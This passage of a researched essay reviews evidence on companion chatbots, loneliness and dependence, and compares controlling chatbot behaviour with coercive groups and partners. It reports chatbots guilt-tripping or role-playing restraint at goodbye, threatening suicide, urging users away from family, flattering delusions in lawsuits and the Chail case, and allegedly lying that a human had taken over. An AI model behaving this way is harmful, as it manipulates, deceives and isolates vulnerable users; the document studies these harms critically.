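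The reply holds only if "accurate" also rules out misleading people with true statements, and if people have time to think. In the experiments on policy questions, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for people to weigh the evidence. Slowing the AI to a human pace preserved roughly 70% of its effect, and losing the rest seems reasonable if it lets people consider what they read.

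Consent is also clearer when the person raises the subject. Suppose a member asks a chatbot whether her leader's prophecy for last year came true. If it didn't, the chatbot can say so, give the evidence, and include the group's response. She chose the question and can check the answer. If the chatbot then argues, unasked, that she should give up her belief in God, it is pursuing somebody else's aim.

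## Do companion chatbots make people dependent or isolated?

A debunking dialogue takes eight minutes, but people return to a companion chatbot night after night because it makes them feel better. Over months, they might become emotionally dependent on it, so that they feel distressed without it or their other relationships suffer. A chatbot might also isolate people who never become attached to it, if they use it when they would otherwise have talked to someone.

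The evidence comes from randomised trials, studies that follow people over time, and surveys or interviews. In a randomised trial, researchers decide who uses the chatbot, so a difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Studies that follow people over time can show whether heavy use comes before or after loneliness, but they are weaker evidence about causes because people choose how much to use the chatbot. Surveys and interviews are weaker still on causes, but they are the best source on what dependence is like for people who have it.

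### Relief after 15 minutes

Short conversations with a companion chatbot make people feel less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran a series of experiments after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app had this effect. In one experiment, paid survey-takers rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after 15 minutes of a randomly assigned activity.

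| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as the human partner, but that partner was another survey-taker, and a friend might have helped more. The comparison with YouTube is less clear than the paper suggests. Loneliness also fell in the YouTube group, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance in such a small group.

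A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, helps explain the effect. Everyone chatted with the same language model, but its instructions varied. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when the model was caring and friendly, and by 2.1 points when it gave formal, task-focused help. A version that could do only arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion made no difference. People rated the friendly version at 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the formal one. Rapport seems to matter a great deal for comfort, although it did little for debunking in the *Just the Facts* experiments.

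The longest of these experiments lasted a week. One group chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat, while a control group only rated their loneliness. On average, a chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7. Over the week, however, loneliness fell at least as fast in the control group as among the people who chatted. The daily chats therefore brought relief, but there was no sign that it built up over the week.

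According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people who were lonelier beforehand also felt better after using the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues claim an effect only over a day and a week, and leave open what happens over longer periods.

### A stranger, a journal and a word game

A team at the University of British Columbia tested whether daily chatbot use has a lasting effect (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Every day for two weeks, some of the 296 first-semester students in the trial texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to act as a supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking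 to a Chatbot*.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, which agrees with the experiments on short-term relief. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks a chatbot conversation doesn't provide the "sense of being known by another person".

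The trial was not an entirely fair comparison between Sam and the human partners. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot*, notes that the student pairs first met briefly in person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Other advantages come with being human. A fellow student can invite someone to a study group, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the result may not apply to people who are. The researchers say that they did not find chatbots harmful, and that companion chatbots might still be valuable for more isolated people.

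*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

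After one week and again after two, however, the people using Replika expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to. This difference had gone by the end of the third week. The chatbot may have given them an appetite for human company or left a need unmet, but we can't tell which from the questions asked.

Few people in these trials became attached enough to keep using the chatbot. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 22% of those who had used the chatbot said they had kept using it, while 62% of those who had played the word games said they had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, in which people encouraged to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study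 in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in well-being relative to students without the app.

These results count against the idea that companions make most people who try them dependent. They are much weaker evidence about rare cases. If 2% of users became dependent (an invented figure), a trial with 78 chatbot users would have about a one-in-five chance of including no such person. In a product with 10 million users, the same rate would mean 200,000 dependent people. The trials also paid people to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, whereas someone who looks for a companion in the middle of the night may use it for hours.

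### Why heavier users were lonelier

The largest trial to last several weeks comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The current version of the paper reports that no assigned condition significantly affected how people fared, although the first version had said that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", as 404 Media reported.

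The trial can compare ways of using a chatbot, but it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used ChatGPT. Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less, but we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

Participants could use ChatGPT for longer than five minutes, and those who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The rest of the trial did not find such harm. Because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, this comparison was not randomised and cannot show that longer use caused these outcomes.

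Suppose two participants are equally lonely on the first day. In the second week, one breaks up with her boyfriend and starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every evening. By the end of the month, she uses it more and is lonelier than the other participant, even if the chatbot made her evenings a little better. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for the breakup, because the two were equally lonely then.

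The result is also compatible with heavy use doing harm. But the associations were small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, and can't show how much of the loneliness came before the heavy use.

### Taking the AI away

A better way to test the effect of heavy use is to assign people an amount of use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and a randomly chosen control group for only one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the control group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

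About 84% of these people said they used AI mostly for productivity rather than companionship. When they couldn't use it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI, and paid more attention to socialising. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore isolate people a little even if they don't depend on it for comfort, because they have fewer reasons to ask a colleague or neighbour for help.

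This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use can increase loneliness, but the effect was small and might not have been statistically significant with slightly different data. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable.

The finding doesn't contradict the Replika trial, because a chatbot's effect on loneliness is likely to depend on what the user would have done instead. Guingrich and Graziano replaced 10 minutes of word games, which few people play to meet others, with 10 minutes of a chatbot. Kraut and Yang removed something that had probably been taking the place of contact with other people.

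### Following people for a year

The longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), is observational. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. At each survey, between a quarter and a third had used chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

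When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next one, four months later. Those who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated at the following survey, so isolation and chatbot use may be reinforcing each other. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected.

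The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and warned against calling them a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be increasing both loneliness and chatbot use. The analysis was also exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

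*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. This fits the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with others, but prediction alone doesn't establish that the chatbot is the cause.

### People with few ties

Lonely people have the most to gain from a companion chatbot's comfort, but perhaps also the most to lose if it replaces the few people they still talk to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users that supports this concern. More intense use at first seemed to be associated with higher well-being, but among people with small social networks it was associated with lower well-being, especially if they had come to the chatbot mainly for companionship.

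People who told the chatbot more sensitive things about themselves also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. The data come from a survey at one point in time. The most distressed people may have the most to confide and the fewest people to tell, so the same pattern could appear even if the chatbot did them no harm.

The survey is more informative about what people use these products for. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but about half described the chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that users donated to the researchers centered on emotional or social support. A sign-up form that asked people their motives would miss most of those who rely on a companion chatbot.

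Guingrich and Graziano looked for a special risk to vulnerable people and did not find one. They identified 31 Replika users who were worse off on a combination of loneliness, mental health, self-esteem and similar measures. These users were no more likely than the other 47 to say that the chatbot had affected their social lives. But the group was small, and people may not notice such an effect. The researchers also selected these users mainly for how they felt, and people who feel terrible can still have others to confide in. The Character.AI survey instead counted how many people its respondents could confide in.

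How human the chatbot seems may matter too. In the Replika trial, people who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see more of a mind in the chatbot. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends, and mostly thought the effect was good. Their social health scores did not show a matching change, so the benefit may have been mainly perceived.

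*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly describes a mixed literature. It reports that companion chatbots are highly useful for isolated people who want to feel heard, but warns that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people without strong human support. The two groups may well be the same people at different times.

### Teenagers

Adolescents are still learning how to disagree with friends, make up afterwards and cope with rejection, and a companion that always responds kindly gives them little practice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by teenagers. Some posters described the chatbot as a comfort, a place to explore who they were, or a way to rehearse difficult conversations. Others wrote about being unable to stop, replacing friends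 with it and falling behind at school.

Users who knew the chatbot was artificial still felt guilty about neglecting it, or grieved when the company changed it or the service went down. Grief when the service went down is a clear sign of emotional dependence, since it shows distress at the chatbot's absence.

The study is useful for recognising dependence, but the posts can't show how common it is among teenagers in general. The researchers searched for words connected with attachment and overuse, and told the AI that picked out quotations to prioritise dependence, distress and loneliness. A teenager who chats with a companion twice a week and gives it no further thought is unlikely to post about it, and the search would probably have missed such a post anyway. An AI also guessed the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams.

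### After losing a whole community

None of these studies recruited people who had left a coercive group, so their results may not apply to someone who has just lost a whole community.

Such a person resembles the people who seemed to do worst in the Character.AI survey. She may have almost no one left to confide in, and she wants company more than help with tasks. If the Replika trial is a guide, her need for company may also make her more likely to see a mind in the chatbot. She may live in a town where everyone she knows has stopped speaking to her, whereas the first-year students in British Columbia were surrounded by other newcomers looking for friends.

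On the worst nights, a companion chatbot could help a former member who is being shunned. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that talking to one for 15 minutes would leave her feeling somewhat less alone, and at 3 a.m. she may have no one else to turn to. She shouldn't have to prove that it will improve her life over the long term before she is allowed to use it.

The danger is that relief makes it easier to put off finding people. Former members often need help with practical tasks such as renting a flat, opening a bank account or applying for a first job. A chatbot can explain these quickly and well, but asking a neighbour might also lead to an invitation to tea, and Kraut and Yang's results suggest that small requests for help like this bring people into contact. A chatbot can give advice about going to a crowded restaurant, but it can't come along, as the coach from Exit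 Sweden did, or introduce anyone to the people there.

Dependence could also hurt her more. If a companion chatbot replaces the group as her only refuge from fear, she again has only one place to turn, and a company can change it, raise its price or shut it down. The teenagers' grief over changes to their chatbots suggests how that might feel. For someone who has already lost her family and friends, it would be a second loss, and it could happen even if the chatbot never sent messages to keep her from logging off.

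Some evidence suggests that she may not turn to a chatbot at all. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants in Folk and Dunn's study felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more for social purposes. But losing a partner is a smaller change than losing everyone, since people who go through a breakup usually still have friends to call.

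The British Columbia trial also suggests a cheap alternative. A charity could pair people who have recently left coercive groups and ask them to text each other every day. They would have that experience in common, and each could give support as well as receive it. The charity would need to choose and supervise the pairs carefully, because two distressed people can make each other worse, and one of them might have joined another controlling group and try to recruit the other. Even so, the evidence that daily contact reduces loneliness over two weeks is stronger for a person than for a companion chatbot. People could still use the chatbot when the other person is asleep.

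## When does a chatbot behave like a controlling partner or group?

A 21-year-old woman told her companion on Character.AI that she wanted to break up. "Please don't leave me," it replied, and threatened to kill itself if she did. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed her and 15 other young adults about their romances with chatbots for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and 13 of the 16 shared excerpts from their chats.

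Another user had based this character on someone with a mental illness in a book the woman didn't know, so the threat may have been faithful role-play that nobody at the company planned. The threat still penalised her for leaving, and the five marks of control don't depend on intent.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Penalising departure is the mark with the best evidence, because researchers have counted how often companion apps do something like it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

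| App | Manipulative replies (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Flourish's score shows that a companion app can let users leave.

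About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something worth staying for. Fifty replies, or one in 20 across the five apps, described physically restraining the user ("Grabs you by the arm before you can leave").

At least 246 of the 1,000 replies used some tactic other than remarks like "You're leaving already?" It seems harsh to call such remarks manipulation, since plenty of human hosts make them. A fairer objection is that the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, so some of the clingy replies may have come from the roles those characters were playing.

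Most users stop typing without saying goodbye, so they never see how the chatbot would reply to a farewell. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 12% of real conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the most involved users are probably the most likely to get a manipulative reply.

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the team had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The paper describes this as up to 14 times more engagement, but the increase in time was small, at 82 seconds.

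Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of people who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one person who answered the companion that had grabbed their arm with "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so the tactics may not benefit the company.

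Spending an extra minute with a chatbot is trivial compared with losing one's family. But the audit tested companions after four exchanges and the experiment tested them after 15 minutes, so neither can show how hard it is for a lonely person to ignore such a message after six months of use.

### Needing the user

Leaders of coercive groups make members need them by being their only source of comfort. Some of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study also told users they needed them. One woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, ChatGPT asked whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He hurried to find out why it seemed worried.

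Six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, so a product's marketing is a poor predictor of whether someone will fall in love with it.

Milder habits were more common, such as ending nearly every reply with a question. One companion agreed that its user should go out and talk to people, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A good friend might say the same, but sooner or later a friend will be busy with other things.

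*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that relationships with AI companions are hard to leave because they have no natural end. People move away or finish therapy, but an AI companion can continue indefinitely, and deleting it can feel like killing it. The paper quotes a Replika user who feared that, if abandoned, the companion would "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space". It doesn't test its hypotheses about harm, but the user's worry shows how protectiveness could keep someone attached without any threat.

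Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence can't establish this, because they spoke to users rather than designers and saw only the excerpts that participants chose. Knox and colleagues list several other possible causes, including training data. A model trained on many love stories might produce jealous messages without anyone intending it. The interviews show that such behaviour occurs on many products, but they can't show how often, since the researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people because they had posted about their AI relationships.

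### Coming between users and their families

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had both a human boyfriend and a companion on Character.AI. When she visited the boyfriend's city, the companion sent her notifications asking "why are you with a person and not me right now?" She had already started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" in chats with the companion because it responded better to that. When another woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her.

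Neither woman reported giving up anyone because of this. Several lawsuits describe much worse outcomes. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and another legal organisation filed seven suits over GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model OpenAI released in May 2024 (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, first used ChatGPT for writing and translation, then began asking it about spirituality. According to her suit, it said her parents belonged to "a story too small for your soul" and encouraged her to quit her job. When worried relatives and friends sent the police to check on her, it told her she didn't have to let them in. She ended up estranged from her family and facing bankruptcy and eviction.

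Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. Deseret News (2025), citing CNN, reports that ChatGPT "repeatedly encouraged him" to stop communicating with his family. His parents allege in their lawsuit that it manipulated him to "self-isolate from his friends and family", according to Futurism. Earlier in July, ChatGPT had told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could do that, it allegedly replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically.

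These are the plaintiffs' allegations. The quoted messages may be genuine, but their lawyers selected them, and a message can encourage someone to withdraw without causing the withdrawal. Depression also makes people avoid their families. A court would need the full chat histories and evidence about each person's life before they used the chatbot.

No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused these harms. California has combined many of the suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case, the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI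 can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let the case continue in April. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument about a parallel suit in state court, but did not decide whether the family's claims are true.

OpenAI told NPR that the November cases are "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". PolitiFact reports that in an earlier suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility. Character.AI's developer denied the claims of a mother who sued over the death of her 14-year-old son.

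*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, which state attorneys general filed in October 2026. The states argue that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

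### The man with the crossbow

According to a court's account of an earlier case, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on Replika.

Chail already had the idea when he joined Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) records that he formed his plan early in 2021, bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. By Christmas he had become psychotic and believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death.

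Some of Sarai's replies encouraged Chail to live, and others encouraged his plan. When Chail wrote that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. But it replied "that's very wise" when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, according to The Journal's report from the court. It also reassured him that he could act earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that death would unite them.

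One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its support may have strengthened his intentions. Yet the chatbot may also have helped to stop the attack. Chail told police he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai saying his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

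By the five marks, this was a weak case of control. Chail wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai, but he was already lonely, and none of the messages in the judge's remarks tried to turn him against his family. The problem was that Sarai agreed with too much of what he told it. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years, starting in a secure hospital. The company behind Replika was not on trial, so the case did not settle whether it bore any responsibility.

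### How a shared delusion can grow

Sycophancy can distort what a person believes even if nobody wants to deceive them. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with or flatter them, so the training can reward such answers, as De Freitas and colleagues note.

An example with invented numbers shows how repeated praise can make an unlikely idea seem probable. Suppose an amateur thinks there is a 1% chance that his mathematical idea is a real discovery. He shows it to a mathematician who praises 90% of real discoveries and 10% of other ideas. If she praises his idea, he should raise his estimate to about 8%. If three such mathematicians praise it independently, he should raise his estimate to about 88%.

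A chatbot that praises every idea gives him no information, so his confidence in the discovery should stay at 1% however often he asks. But if he treats three rounds of its praise like the opinions of three mathematicians, his confidence will also reach 88%. He then writes with more confidence, so the conversation on which the model bases each reply contains more and more text that treats the discovery as real. This can happen even when the user is sincere and the company only wanted a pleasant product.

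Something like this seems to have happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto and one of the seven plaintiffs. *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that he asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. It soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world and that his mathematics could break encryption. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. His suit says he asked more than 50 times whether ChatGPT was telling the truth, and that it reassured him every time. ChatGPT also allegedly told him that his family and friends were concerned because they failed to grasp his ideas, much as a coercive group explains away outsiders' criticism.

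Brooks began contacting government authorities about the danger to cybersecurity, and started to doubt when nobody responded. He then took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. A second chatbot therefore helped free him from the first, rather like the lone dissenter in Asch's conformity experiments. It could help partly because nothing stopped him from asking it. But turning to Gemini won't always help, since people have reported similar experiences with it and with Claude.

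### The Human Line Project

Brooks helped found the Human Line Project, a support group with about 200 members. Some are recovering from what they call "spirals", and others are relatives or friends of people who had one. Another founder, Etienne Brisson, had a relative who spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Around ten answered, and six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay. Because he was searching for people in trouble, the replies show how serious some cases are but not how often they occur.

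Members talk in text channels and on weekly calls. One moderator, James, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, and realised what was happening when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He told NPR that people in the group disagree with him and answer slowly, which ChatGPT never did. Like Exit Sweden's coaches, the group's moderators have been through the experience themselves, but they make clear that they don't replace professional therapy.

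The mix of members causes another kind of friction. People who have just come out of a spiral may still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets someone who blames a chatbot for the loss of their wife. But listening to them reminds James where he could have ended up. Relatives learn that the chatbot made the person feel important and heard, which may hurt but could also help them talk to that person. Michigan Public quotes Brooks as saying "the cure is human connection". Nobody has tested whether members recover faster than people who never join.

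### Whose purpose does the affection serve?

Most users know that a company sells the app, but they may find it harder to tell which messages serve the company. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She still came to think that the companion feared being ignored and needed her companionship to feel alive.

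Another participant described a more direct link to money. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he angrily blocked her, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. The charge was no secret, but if the company staged the quarrel to make her pay, that would be a clear case of hidden purpose. Her account doesn't establish whether the company planned it or the model was imitating a lovers' quarrel on an app that happened to charge by the message.

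Chatbot companies have a commercial motive to keep people using their products. All the apps in the goodbye audit except Flourish sold premium extras, and three showed advertisements. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. That explicit goal is better evidence of intent than any single clingy message, but engagement can also rise because people like a product.

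### How common is this?

Nobody knows how often chatbots show several marks of control to the same person. The closest available count is of users' behaviour. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) classified 14 signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They checked 114 chat histories donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI for these signs and, separately, for harm connected with the chatbot.

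| What the coders found | Chat histories (of 114) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sign of overreliance | 72 | 63% |
| User treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| User depends on it for emotional support | 16 | 14% |
| User claims that only the chatbot meets a need | 5 | 4% |
| User sees no need to talk to others | 5 | 4% |
| User returns compulsively | 1 | 1% |
| At least one harm | 12 | 10.5% |

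The 63% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes a person who asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". The harms also vary a lot. One man was distressed when he told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it asked for his name. That was a bad answer, but it had little to do with control. Nguyen and colleagues themselves stress that signs of overreliance don't necessarily lead to harm.

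The study could also have missed serious cases. The researchers removed 41 role-play histories, where a jealous or threatening character would be most likely to appear. Half of the histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show a slow retreat from friends. The coders labelled what users wrote, so the figures don't show whether a chatbot had encouraged it. Language models detected 12 of the 14 signs reasonably well but missed every instance of the two rarest, which were compulsive return and the sign closest to isolation, seeing no need to talk to others.

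The only large estimate for delusions comes from OpenAI, which says that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. Many of them might have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. But a chatbot that agrees too readily will talk to a great many people for whom agreement is dangerous.

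### How far the comparison with cults goes

A coercive group has people to enforce its rules. Members can report a doubter, and relatives can stop speaking to someone who leaves. A chatbot has no such members, and it can't lock someone in or persuade their relatives to cut off contact. A user can delete the app in seconds, although one man in Chen and Hiniker's study kept going back to Kindroid because his AI companions could wave and move their faces when they talked.

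When a chatbot is controlling, it often resembles a partner more than a group. Several companion chatbots accused users of being unfaithful, and the one that threatened suicide had also told the woman to change her dress before a party. This put her in a mild version of the bind that Stein describes, because the chatbot that comforted her had also begun to frighten her. However, it couldn't wait outside her workplace as a violent partner could.

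A chatbot is much more available than a leader or a partner. Leaders sleep and divide their attention among followers, while a companion chatbot can answer at any hour and may remember what a user said months ago. Someone who spends every free evening with it can end up hearing from almost no one else, even though nobody is keeping them from other people.

The relationship between the woman and the AI boyfriend who blocked her comes closest to showing all five marks. Her companion praised her habit of giving up when things got hard, suggested that her parents didn't understand her, promised always to support her, punished her after arguments, and cost her money when she tried to reconcile. Each sign is weak on its own. She doesn't seem to have lost contact with her parents, and the punishment was for quarrelling rather than for leaving. Together, though, the five would still give a friend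 good reason to worry.

A chatbot would be much more like a controlling partner or group if a coercive group ran it. Members could then punish anyone who stopped using it, and leaders could read the doubts people confided to it.

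## Which design features separate help from control?

Whether a chatbot helps or controls its users depends partly on its makers' choices, such as how it responds when a user says goodbye, what it remembers, how it talks and how it earns money.

The table compares eight design features. "Experimental" means that researchers randomly assigned people to versions with and without the feature, or did something close to that.

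| Feature | Mark of control it counters | Evidence | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed purpose | Hiding whose purpose is served | Experimental | Anything from almost nothing to half the persuasive effect |
| Accurate evidence in place of emotional pull | Narrowing or distorting information | Experimental, for beliefs | Minds may change while behaviour doesn't |
| Planned end | Making oneself needed | Argued only | May cut someone off in a bad week |
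| Limits on memory and persona | Making oneself needed | Experimental | Less comfort at first, and having to repeat a painful story |
| No pressure at goodbye | Penalising departure | Experimental | A minute or so of use |
| Referral to people | Cutting a person off from others | Mostly argued | The person may ignore it, or the service may be poor |
| Protection of the user's data | Penalising departure | Argued only | Staff may miss signs of danger |
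| Income that doesn't depend on time spent | Hiding whose purpose is served | Observational, from one app | Somebody else has to pay |

### Saying what the chatbot is for

Telling people they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to make them more careful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

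A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This loss of persuasive effect is much larger than the one that announcing the aim seemed to cause in the debunking experiment, though that experiment was too small to be conclusive.

The instructions that people read may explain some of the difference. They included an order to conceal the persuasive goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious and which an honest helper would not have. The researchers tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their separate effects are unknown. Policy opinions also depend partly on values, while the debunking dialogues dealt with claims of fact.

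People who had read the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but they didn't leave sooner. After the two compulsory rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label. Outside an experiment, some would never have started the conversation. Even so, losing half the effect seems acceptable for a helper, because the people it still persuades know its purpose.

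### Evidence can change a mind and leave behaviour alone

An AI that relies on accurate evidence keeps much of its power to change beliefs, since facts accounted for most of the persuasion in the debunking dialogues, but the same may not hold for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that how much people said they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved (a correlation of 0.85), but not how far their behaviour did (−0.16). In the same experiment, arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition.

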